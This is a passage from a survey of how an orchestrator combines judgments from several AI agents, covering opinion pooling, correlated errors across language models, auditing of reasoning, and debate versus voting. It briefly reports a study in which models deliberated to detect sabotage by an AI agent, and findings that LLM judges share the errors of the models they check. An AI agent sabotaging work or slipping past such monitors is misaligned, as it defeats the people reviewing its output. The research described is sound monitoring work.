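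*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops the premise-based approach for probabilities. The group first pools the probabilities of the basic propositions and then derives the rest. To calculate the probability of the release from those of p and q, it also needs an estimate of how strongly p and q are correlated. It might get this by combining the correlations implied by each member's probabilities. If the owner knows that rushed updates tend to fail on both counts, then p and q also tend to be true together, so the release is more probable than 0.55 × 0.55.

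Impossibility results are less restrictive for probabilities than for yes or no judgments. Dietrich and List consider pooling rules that meet two conditions. The pooled probability of each premise depends only on the agents' probabilities for that premise, and the system keeps every certainty that all the agents share, including certainties about combinations of premises. They prove that, with three or more logically independent premises, the pooled probability of each premise must be a weighted average of the agents' probabilities for it, whereas comparable conditions for yes or no judgments allow only dictatorship.

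These conditions still rule out giving specialists extra weight on their own subjects, even with only two premises, because such weights bring back the conflict between expert rights and unanimity described in the previous section. An orchestrator that weights agents by subject will sometimes override a verdict they all agree on.

### An orchestrator that updates as messages arrive

So far the orchestrator has collected all the reports before combining them. In the design that Papamarkou and colleagues propose for a team of coding agents, the orchestrator instead updates its probability that the code will pass its tests after every message, and decides each time whether to ask for another. It uses this formula:

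new belief in an outcome ∝ old belief × (probability of the message given that outcome)^α

The sign ∝ means the orchestrator rescales the results to sum to one. The exponent α measures how much the orchestrator trusts the agent. At α = 1 the message counts in full, and at α = 0 it would have no effect.

Suppose the code has a probability of 0.6 of passing, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The code writer reports success, a message twice as likely when code passes as when it fails. The orchestrator gives the writer an exponent of 0.5, so the odds rise by a factor of √2 and the probability becomes 0.68. A safety checker with an exponent of 1 then issues a warning four times as likely when code fails as when it passes, which lowers the probability to 0.35.

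These likelihoods are hard to specify when an agent's message is free text. Papamarkou and colleagues propose learning them from logs of past tasks, by fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the message. They concede that this may only move the difficulty to another step, but say the orchestrator can keep checking the fitted model against outcomes and reduce the exponents when the model drifts.

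#### Learning the exponents

The exponents can also come from past performance. After each task, the orchestrator looks up the probability that the fitted model, given the agent's message, assigned to the actual outcome. The agent's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest giving each agent a weight proportional to exp(−βL), where L is its total loss and β controls how strongly the weights respond to losses. The orchestrator rescales the weights to sum to one and multiplies them by a chosen maximum, α_max, to get the exponents.

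Setting α_max is partly a judgment about how much evidence the agents share, because it determines how strongly their agreement counts. Two equally good agents each get an exponent of α_max/2. If α_max is 1, the exponents sum to one and the update becomes a geometric pool, so two agents that both report 0.8 with an even prior give a combined probability of 0.8. If α_max is 2, both messages count in full, as in a multiplicative pool, and the combined probability is 0.94.

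The formula unfairly lowers the weight of agents that the orchestrator consults more often, because every prediction short of certainty adds to an agent's total charge. Suppose two agents have an average charge of 0.3, but one has answered 20 times and the other ten. With β = 0.5, the first agent gets less than a quarter of the second's weight. Using average charges, or testing both agents on the same tasks, would avoid this. Papamarkou and colleagues also allow the orchestrator to tune the exponents directly on tasks set aside for the purpose.

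#### When to stop asking

The orchestrator should consult another agent only if the answer is worth more than it costs. Suppose the code has a probability of 0.7 of passing, and a wrong decision in either direction costs the owner £10. Accepting the code now has an expected loss of £3. A "no" from an agent with a reliability of 0.8 would lower the probability to 0.37, so the orchestrator would reject the code instead. Following this agent's advice reduces the expected loss to £2, so the orchestrator should pay up to £1 for it. An agent with a reliability of 0.65 is worth nothing here, because even its "no" would leave the probability above one half.

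Looking only one step ahead can make the orchestrator stop asking too soon. Two independent "no" answers from agents at 0.65 would lower the probability to 0.40 and change the decision, although one alone would not. Papamarkou and colleagues still recommend one-step estimates or other approximations, because calculating the value of every possible sequence of questions usually takes too much computation. A simpler rule is to stop once the probability of one answer passes a threshold set by the user. If the orchestrator is still unsure, it can hand the question to a person.

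#### Whether the extra machinery is worth it

As a position paper, *Position* offers design patterns and reports no experiment comparing such an orchestrator with a simpler one. The rival view is that good prompts and fixed workflows are enough, since language models can already weigh several reports in ordinary language and may do so in a roughly Bayesian way without explicit probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that systems without explicit probabilities perform worse, but they expect the advantage to appear in long, high-stakes tasks, where uncertainty builds up and sources overlap.

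Explicit probabilities are most justified when the orchestrator often makes the same kind of decision and learns the results. A shop that releases updates every week could gradually build the necessary record. For a one-time decision, such as whether the owner should move to a new payment provider, there may be no past cases from which to learn the likelihoods, so the calculation would rest on guesses.

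### What weighting achieved with small models

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, tested several ways of combining answers from seven small open language models released in 2024. The models answered mathematics and science questions independently, and never saw each other's answers. Each model produced 50 answers to every question. Zhang and Yao drew 20 of these at random, used the share that agreed as a measure of the model's confidence, and averaged the results over ten such draws. Zhang and Yao then varied three features of the rule:

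- *Trust*: whether all models have equal weight, or more accurate models have more. The weight is the model's accuracy raised to a power, and a higher power concentrates trust in the best models.
- *Accumulation*: whether to add up the support of all the models that favour an answer, or count only its strongest supporter.
- *Agreement*: whether to count only each model's most frequent answer, or all the answers it gave.

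Trust made the largest difference. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and two that are mainly or partly about science (GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

| Benchmark | Best rule with equal weights | Best rule overall | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| GSM8K | 90.5 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| GPQA | 39.1 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
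| MMLU-Pro | 63.0 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

Adding up support instead of counting only the strongest supporter changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Once the weights were tuned, using all of a model's answers instead of only its most frequent one also changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. On MATH-500, one model was so much better than the rest that the weighted vote mostly just reproduced its answers, as in the vote where one agent at 0.9 outweighs four at 0.6.

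The best rules in the table look better than they would in use, because Zhang and Yao selected and scored them on the same questions. In a separate test, they chose the rule on some questions and scored it on others. With all seven models, the chosen rule beat the best single model by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro and about half a point on GSM8K and GPQA, and matched it on MATH-500. It beat a plain majority vote by about six points on MATH-500 but only 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm that equal votes can do, and little came from combining the models' knowledge.

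Precise weights were unnecessary on the two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. Weights based only on the models' ranking from best to worst did about as well as weights based on log-odds or powers of accuracy. This is encouraging for an orchestrator with few test cases, since it is easier to learn which agent is better than by how much.

Choosing the right models could also replace weighting. Accuracy typically peaked with three or four models and then fell as weaker ones were added. On GSM8K, the best group of three reached 93.3 per cent, and an unweighted majority vote of the same three was equally accurate.

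On GPQA, at least one model had the right answer to 78.5 per cent of the questions, but the best rule chose it for only 43.3 per cent. Zhang and Yao conclude that having the right answer in the pool doesn't make it easy to identify. The gap partly reflects luck, however. GPQA questions have four options, so if seven models guessed at random, at least one would be right 87 per cent of the time.

All the models worked from the same questions without tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about specialists that hold separate evidence, whose reports should be more valuable to combine. But its method of measuring influence also applies to those specialists. Zhang and Yao compared how strongly each model supported the chosen answers with how much accuracy changed when they removed that model. On the science benchmarks, several models strongly supported the chosen answers but added nothing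 to accuracy, and removing some of them improved it. The shop's orchestrator could run the same check on its saved reports by leaving out one agent at a time and counting how many past decisions would have been better or worse.

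## Errors that specialists share

Agreement between specialists is strong evidence only if they could have erred independently. Agents that run on the same language model share its blind spots, and even agents on different models may have learned from the same web pages, retrieved the same faulty document or received the same misleading prompt from the orchestrator. If all three of the shop's agents accept q because they misread the same line of code, their agreement gives the owner no more evidence for q than one agent's judgment would.

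### Correlated answers and correlated errors

Competent agents often agree because they are both right, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that they share errors. Two agents that are each right about a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, agree in 82 per cent of cases and are wrong together in 1 per cent. If two equally accurate agents are wrong together in 5 per cent of cases, their rate of agreement rises only to 90 per cent, but the share of their agreed answers that are wrong rises from 1.2 to 5.6 per cent.

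The usual measure of shared error compares how often two agents are wrong together with how often they would be by coincidence. If both have the error rate e, the correlation between their errors is

r = (probability that both are wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they are always wrong together. In the example it is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. When a question has several wrong options, researchers also count how often two agents that are both wrong choose the same one.

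### Two models of a panel with shared errors

If n agents are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The divisor is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the vote count. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this factor to work by Philip Boland in 1989 and Krishna Ladha in 1992. Ten votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to less than two. Ladha showed that a majority can still be right more often than a single member if the average correlation is low enough.

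In the second model, one cause can mislead all the agents. Suppose a comment in the shop's code wrongly states that another part of the system checks who is asking for an order, and every agent that reads the comment believes it. If such a cause is present with probability z, adding votes can't raise accuracy above about 1 − z. Dietrich and List proved a similar result in 2004 for jurors who all see the same evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

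Suppose that something misleads every agent in 10 per cent of cases (z = 0.1), and that in the rest each agent is independently right 80 per cent of the time. One agent is then right in 72 per cent of all cases, a majority of three in 81 per cent and a majority of eleven in 89 per cent, just below the limit of 90. Unanimous answers become less reliable as the panel grows. They are wrong 19 per cent of the time with three agents and 56 per cent of the time with eleven, because eleven agents rarely all agree unless something misleads them all. Real panels are wrong less often than this when they agree, since some questions are so easy that every agent gets them right.

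The two models can't replace each other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of agents don't determine how often all the agents fail together. These two panels of three illustrate the point:

| Share of cases | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No agent wrong | 78% | 82% |
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 6% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 12% |
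| All three wrong | 4% | 0% |

In both panels each agent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and each pair is wrong together in 4 per cent, so the first formula gives both panels a value of 1.8 votes. But the majority is wrong in 4 per cent of cases in panel A and 12 per cent in panel B, which is worse than a single agent. Panel B also has more room for improvement, because some agent always has the right answer, whereas in panel A no method of choosing among the agents' answers can be right more than 96 per cent of the time. An orchestrator therefore has to count joint failures on old updates directly.

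### Measurements across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13 and 33 per cent. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are plausible enough that even models with little else in common choose them, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

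Models from the same company had more correlated errors, as did models with the same architecture. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. This is a problem for an orchestrator, because the most accurate agents are also the most likely to be wrong together.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the first formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from that of most of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with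 the same error rates but independent mistakes. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Weighting the models by accuracy added 0.2 percentage points, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies also helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies.

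Two narrower studies also found that models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

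Chen measured total failure, where every model gets the same question wrong, in a pool of 67 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Not every model took every test.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
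| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

Every model failed on only 17 questions in mathematics and five in programming. Still, the mathematics rate is more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, as one would expect if some questions mislead every model. The count for science is zero partly because models sometimes guessed the right answer option, as in Zhang and Yao's experiment. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed on ten of them. In the shop, too, when only one agent correctly says "no", it may be guessing.

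Using different models can still help if they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of them. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average on one benchmark, but its 2.0-point lead on MATH-500 was not statistically significant.

An orchestrator can also stop a large family of related models from dominating the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, proposes giving each model family one vote, because a large family with highly correlated errors is worth about one vote. This method has no advantage if all the families are the same size. An orchestrator that pools probabilities can get a similar effect by lowering the reliability exponents of agents that share a model.

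### Different roles on one model

The simplest way to create specialists is to give one model several prompts, such as "you are a security expert" and "you are a tester". In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested how independent such agents are. Three GPT-5.5 agents, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's errors were sometimes more independent. Their correlation with the advocate's was as low as 0.29 on one dataset but 0.98 on another. By the first formula, the three agents were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The agents read one another's arguments between two rounds, which may explain some of the correlation.

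The skeptic's partial independence did little good because the panel's rule considered its veto only when no two agents agreed. Rewriting the prompts didn't solve the problem either. Of 120 test items, 49 were wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives. *MARS* (2025) gave reviewers distinct personalities and found only a marginal improvement on a single benchmark.

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a team much like the shop's. Reviewers for security, correctness, efficiency and readability commented on code, and another agent revised it over several rounds. The code had fewer vulnerabilities overall, but the agents' shared errors made some kinds of vulnerability more common. Mixing models from different families didn't remove the problem. Part of the problem comes from agents converging as they exchange comments, which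 the next section covers.

Role prompts provide little independence when several agents answer the same question. They can still improve coverage, because an agent told to look for security holes may open files that a tester would ignore. The orchestrator should take into account what the security agent examined, but should not treat its agreement with the tester as a second independent opinion.

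### Auditing a tree of reasoning

If repeated answers are weak evidence, the orchestrator can examine the reasons behind them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a method that looks for where the agents' arguments diverge.

Suppose three agents assess the shop's new order page. All three notice that the page fetches an order using the number in its web address. Two assume that the server checks who is asking, and accept q. The third reads the server's code, finds no such check, and rejects q. The method handles the disagreement like this:

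1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each containing one claim or calculation.
2. It places the steps in a tree. A step that means nearly the same as one already at that point joins it, and any other step starts a new branch. The two agents that made the same assumption now share a branch.
3. It finds the points where the tree divides. Here, the division comes right after the shared observation about the order number.
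4. A language model called the auditor compares the next few steps on each branch. It looks for factual errors, faulty logic, ignored requirements and unsupported assumptions. It can see how many agents support each branch, but its instructions are to judge the reasoning and not its popularity.
5. It follows the chosen branch to the next division and repeats the check until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

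In the shop, the auditor should notice that one branch cites the server's code and the other only assumes what the code does. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, varying which was more popular so that it couldn't learn to simply favor the more popular branch.

They tested the method with small models on four benchmarks, using four existing systems to produce the agents' reasoning. On average, it scored 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting and about 3.7 points higher than a model that judged the complete answers. The next table separates cases where the majority was right from cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

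| Percentage correct | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model as judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Tree audit | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

The audit occasionally overturns a correct majority, so its value depends on how common correct majorities are relative to wrong ones that it could correct. On GSM8K, it beats voting unless correct majorities are more than about 24 times as common. The ordinary judge beats voting there only if these correctable wrong majorities outnumber correct ones by about three to two. The audit also used about 45 per cent fewer tokens than the judge because it read only the parts of the reasoning near each point where the agents diverged.

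Further tests on factual questions suggest that the tree helps even when the auditor has no special training. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires combining several facts, voting scored 29.8 per cent, the ordinary judge 30.5, an untrained auditor 32.3 and a trained one 34.2.

The audit's advantage over voting shrinks as the agents improve. With the strongest model tested, which has seven billion parameters, the audit beat voting on GSM8K by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, because voting was already right about 93 per cent of the time. The audit also can't find an answer that no agent proposed. On MuSiQue, no agent had proposed the right answer in 83 per cent of the cases where the majority was wrong. In the shop, if all three agents assume that the server checks who is asking, the tree doesn't branch and the auditor has nothing to compare.

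### Argument graphs and competing hypotheses

ARGORA (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compares arguments instead of counting them. Each expert proposes an answer, and the experts then add arguments that support or attack it. The orchestrator gives every argument an initial score between 0 and 1. A formula then works up to the proposed answers, raising the score of an argument that has strong support and lowering the score of one under strong attack. ARGORA drops arguments that are too similar to ones already included, so that repetition doesn't inflate an answer's score.

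ARGORA's main advantage over the tree audit is that it can identify which argument decided the outcome. It removes one argument at a time, recalculates the scores and measures the change. If removing "the server checks who is asking" would turn the shop's verdict from "secure" to "insecure", the orchestrator can verify that claim first. ARGORA also has a model that hasn't seen the scores judge the discussion. It adopts that model's choice only if the model is sufficiently confident and removing a single argument would make the graph produce the same answer. Jin and colleagues report competitive accuracy, and found that in cases of initial disagreement, discussion corrected the outcome more often than it spoiled it. However, the initial scores come from a language model, so an error it shares with the experts enters the calculation at the start.

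*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues) adapts the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method for intelligence analysts. The deciding agent lists the possible answers and all the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each answer. It reviews the marks for bias, prefers the answer with the least evidence against it, and tries to refute that answer before accepting it. Comparing answers by the evidence against them helps keep evidence that fits every answer, such as a "yes" from an agent that approves everything, from favoring one of them. Unlike the other two methods, AgentCDM has no separate step for merging repeated arguments.

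When each model followed this procedure from a prompt alone, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 67.9 per cent, compared with about 66 for voting and for a decider without the procedure. A specially trained decider reached 77.5. That larger gain is harder to interpret, because the comparison methods had no such training and the decider may have become better at answering the questions itself. On the hardest benchmark, GPT-4 scored 69.0 per cent when it worked alone but 64.2 when it was prompted to use the procedure to combine its own answers.

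### When the judge makes the same mistake

All three methods rely on a language model to recognise good reasoning, and that model may share the specialists' errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by having models grade other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by more when they came from the same company. It gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

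A judge may also prefer an argument because it sounds right. *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models were susceptible to plausible misinformation on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, they showed some ability to tell good arguments from bad, but it was fragile. In *MARS*, aggressive reviewers often found fault with correct answers, which could confuse the deciding agent into changing them. The order of the options can also affect a judge's decisions. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches, their trained auditor changed 12 per cent of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6 per cent on another benchmark, though its overall accuracy hardly changed.

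Outside tests partly solve this problem, because their results don't depend on what a language model finds convincing. The orchestrator can log in to a copy of the shop as one customer and request another customer's order. If the order appears, the update has a serious hole, even if every agent believed the comment in the code.

Suppose three agents all agree that an update has no serious security hole, and such verdicts have been wrong 9 per cent of the time. A fourth agent on the same model would probably repeat any mistake, so its agreement adds little. A testing tool that detects 60 per cent of serious holes and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of secure updates is much more useful. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hole falls from 9 to 4 per cent, and if it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 54 per cent. These figures assume that the holes the agents miss are no harder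 for the tool to find than other holes.

Tools don't remove the dependence entirely, because an agent usually decides what to test. If every agent misunderstands which discount codes the owner wants, a test one of them writes will confirm the misunderstanding. There is also little experimental support for giving agents different tools or evidence. Ji recommends it but didn't test it, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise recommends better models or outside sources over consensus.

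Disagreement among specialists shows the orchestrator where a test would be most informative, but specialists that share an error can all agree. The orchestrator should therefore also test a random sample of the updates they unanimously approve, which would show how often unanimous approval is wrong in the owner's own shop.

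## Letting the specialists discuss before they decide

An orchestrator can let its specialists read one another's reports before it combines them. In the shop, the security agent could show the other two how it opened another customer's order, and they might change their judgments about q. But they might instead wrongly persuade the security agent that its attack would never work on the live site, and the owner would lose a correct warning.

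The possible arrangements differ in how much contact the agents have:

- In *independent voting*, each agent answers without seeing the other answers, and the orchestrator counts them.
- In *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasons and revises its own. After a few rounds, the orchestrator takes a vote.
- In *deliberation*, the agents hold a conversation, usually with the aim of agreeing on one answer.

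Researchers also use "debate" for a contest in which two agents argue assigned sides before a judge, which is a different method.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

The advantage of multi-agent debate over a single agent could come from combining several answers or from the discussion between agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two in *Debate or Vote*. They put questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic, to five copies of a model, and compared a vote before any discussion with votes afterwards.

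| Average percentage correct | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting alone did better than debate, and extra rounds made debate worse. An agent that merged the others' answers (last row) did worse than one agent working alone, which should worry anyone building an orchestrator. Much of Qwen's loss in that setup came from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 81 to 43 per cent. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few benchmarks. On medical questions, for example, two rounds raised Qwen's score from 79.4 to 80.5 per cent.

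### Why discussion may leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer. An answer's share of the points is both the agent's belief in it and the probability that the agent gives it. In each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it.

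Suppose three copies of an agent each start with three points for the right answer about q and two for the wrong one, a belief of 0.60 in the right answer. Each adds three points after the first round.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of exactly 0.60. The average new belief equals the old one whatever the starting tally. If an agent has M points in total and a belief of p in the right answer, it has pM points for that answer. On average, pn of the n answers it reads are right, so its expected new belief is (pM + pn)/(M + n), which equals p. A particular discussion may therefore raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the average change is zero. A process whose expected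 next value is always its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a *martingale*.

Voting helps, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem. Before any discussion, a vote of these three agents is right 64.8 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, that falls to 64.2 per cent, because the agents have added the same points to their tallies and now tend to be wrong together.

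The theorem's symmetry condition requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. Identical agents that all read one another meet it, but specialists don't. Suppose the security agent has a belief of 0.9 in the right answer about q and the other two have 0.6, with five points each. After one round, the security agent's expected belief falls to 0.83, while the others' rises to 0.64. The group's average stays at 0.70, as expected from Choi and colleagues' further result that the pooled belief of unequal agents is also a martingale if they all read one another. The security agent loses as much as the other two gain together, so an owner who could have relied on the security agent is worse off.

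The theorem also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. A "no" backed by a working attack on the shop would add one point, the same as a guessed "no". In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But it would also stay flat if agents weighed arguments but were persuaded equally often by good and bad ones.

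To test how much biasing a debate towards correct answers would help, Choi and colleagues kept agents from changing their answers once they were right. This raised Qwen's score in five-round debates from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, but it requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30 per cent of the time, scored 75.8 per cent, still below the 76.9 per cent for voting without discussion.

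### Giving right answers more pull

Several research groups responded in 2026 by changing one of the theorem's assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and trained the agents to report confidence accurately and to use one another's reports. They prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if more confident answers are more often right. In the example above, if agents were less confident when wrong, so that wrong answers added only half a point, the expected belief after one round would rise from 0.60 to 0.64. If agents were more confident when wrong, so that right answers added half a point and wrong ones a full point, it would fall to 0.55.

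Zhu and colleagues also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten from a model and choosing the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one was right from 79 to 91 per cent with Qwen, and from 74 to 90 per cent with Llama. With both changes, average accuracy on six benchmarks was higher than with voting, by 1.7 percentage points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Agents that started from varied answers but trained without the confidence reward gained 1.5 points with Llama and nothing with Qwen, so confidence seems to have contributed something. The evidence for diversity is weaker. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of the first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. On a yes-or-no question such as q, choosing varied answers can only ensure that some agent argues for each side.

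A right answer also has to survive the final decision. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain from debate over voting into three parts:

gain = (cases where only a minority is right × share rescued) + (cases where nobody is right × share solved) − (cases where the majority is right × share spoiled)

Suppose the majority is right about 80 per cent of updates, only a minority about 12 per cent, and nobody about 8 per cent. If discussion corrects half of the minority cases and a tenth of the cases where nobody was right, but overturns 5 per cent of the correct majorities, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.8 − 4 = 2.8 percentage points. If it overturns 10 per cent of the correct majorities, accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

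Zhao and colleagues then tested whether agents just count answers. They took saved debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and changed only the messages that one agent read. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised that agent's accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 per cent on average. Counting alone could explain that gain, so they also compared correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The agent favoured the right answer more after reading the correct explanation than after reading the incorrect one, with both models and on both benchmarks. This contradicts the assumption that agents only count answers, at least for these models.

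The exchange itself also helped. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the agents' first answers and to their answers after three rounds of debate. Average accuracy was 76.5 per cent without debate and 78.5 per cent with it. The effect varied with the model and the task. An older Qwen model with three billion parameters gained nothing from debate, while a newer one with four billion improved. On one mathematics benchmark, every group of agents built on the OLMo model ended up less accurate than its own initial vote, though a minority of agents often had the right answer.

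*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also addresses how agents react to what they read. Its training makes an agent's private criticism of the discussion more accurate, which again produces an upward drift. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, instead limit when agents talk. A leading agent answers alone, and consults others one at a time only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest it is unsure. They report accuracy comparable to that of full multi-agent methods, with about 1.3 times the computation of a single agent. Their proof that consultation helps assumes that the leader is not misled when none of the agents it consults has the right answer. The method also can't correct a leader that is confident and wrong.

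### Deliberation among three different models

The best evidence for discussion comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), which took a procedure that had improved people's estimates and adapted it for three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). Each model first gave a private answer. The three then exchanged short messages, averaging seven words, for up to ten rounds while trying to agree. In three of the four studies, each model then gave a new private answer.

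| Task | Cases | Deliberation compared with averaging independent answers | Best single model compared with deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of discs in a jar | 14 photographs | Squared error fell from 0.195 to 0.164 (log scale) | Gemini was better |
| Predicting which conference papers reviewers accepted | 100 papers | More accurate | Claude was better |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 25 sabotaged and 25 harmless records | More accurate in 19 of the 25 sabotaged records | No clear difference |
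| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 events | More accurate in 31 of the 44 events | Gemini was better |

The improvement was consistent but often modest. Even after deliberation, a typical estimate of the number of discs was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The sabotage result is more encouraging for a security review, because the models detected more sabotage without raising false alarms about harmless records. The football forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models had no news from 2026.

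Talking worked better than showing each model the others' numbers, which suggests that the reasons mattered. But when Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss the discs and the conference papers, the copies did no better afterward than the average of their independent answers. This fits the martingale theorem, which covers identical agents.

On three of the four tasks, however, one model alone was more accurate than the group's consensus. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues answer that nobody could have known in advance which model it would be, since Gemini was best on the discs and worst at spotting sabotage. That is a good argument for deliberation on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but a weaker one when the orchestrator has already tested its agents on similar questions and can use the weights described earlier. The gain from deliberation was measured against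 a simple average, so some of it may have come from the weaker models moving towards the strongest. Unequal weights could achieve the same effect without discussion.

### What only one agent knows

In these experiments, the agents all had the same question and material. Discussion can help more when each agent knows something the others don't. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student body president. They gave some facts to every member and others to only one, so that the best candidate looked best only to someone who had all the facts. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew and usually chose a worse candidate.

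Facts that everyone knows come up more often in discussion partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three people independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, compared with 0.4 for a fact known to only one.

The shop could face a hidden profile too. Suppose the testing agent finds that order confirmations open without a login, which is harmless if nobody can guess the link. The general review agent notices that each link ends in the order number. The security agent notices that the update gives orders sequential numbers. None of these facts is serious by itself, so all three agents accept q. Together they mean that anyone can read every customer's order by counting up through the order numbers. No vote or opinion pool can find this hole, because no agent's judgment reflects it,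 so somebody has to put the three facts together.

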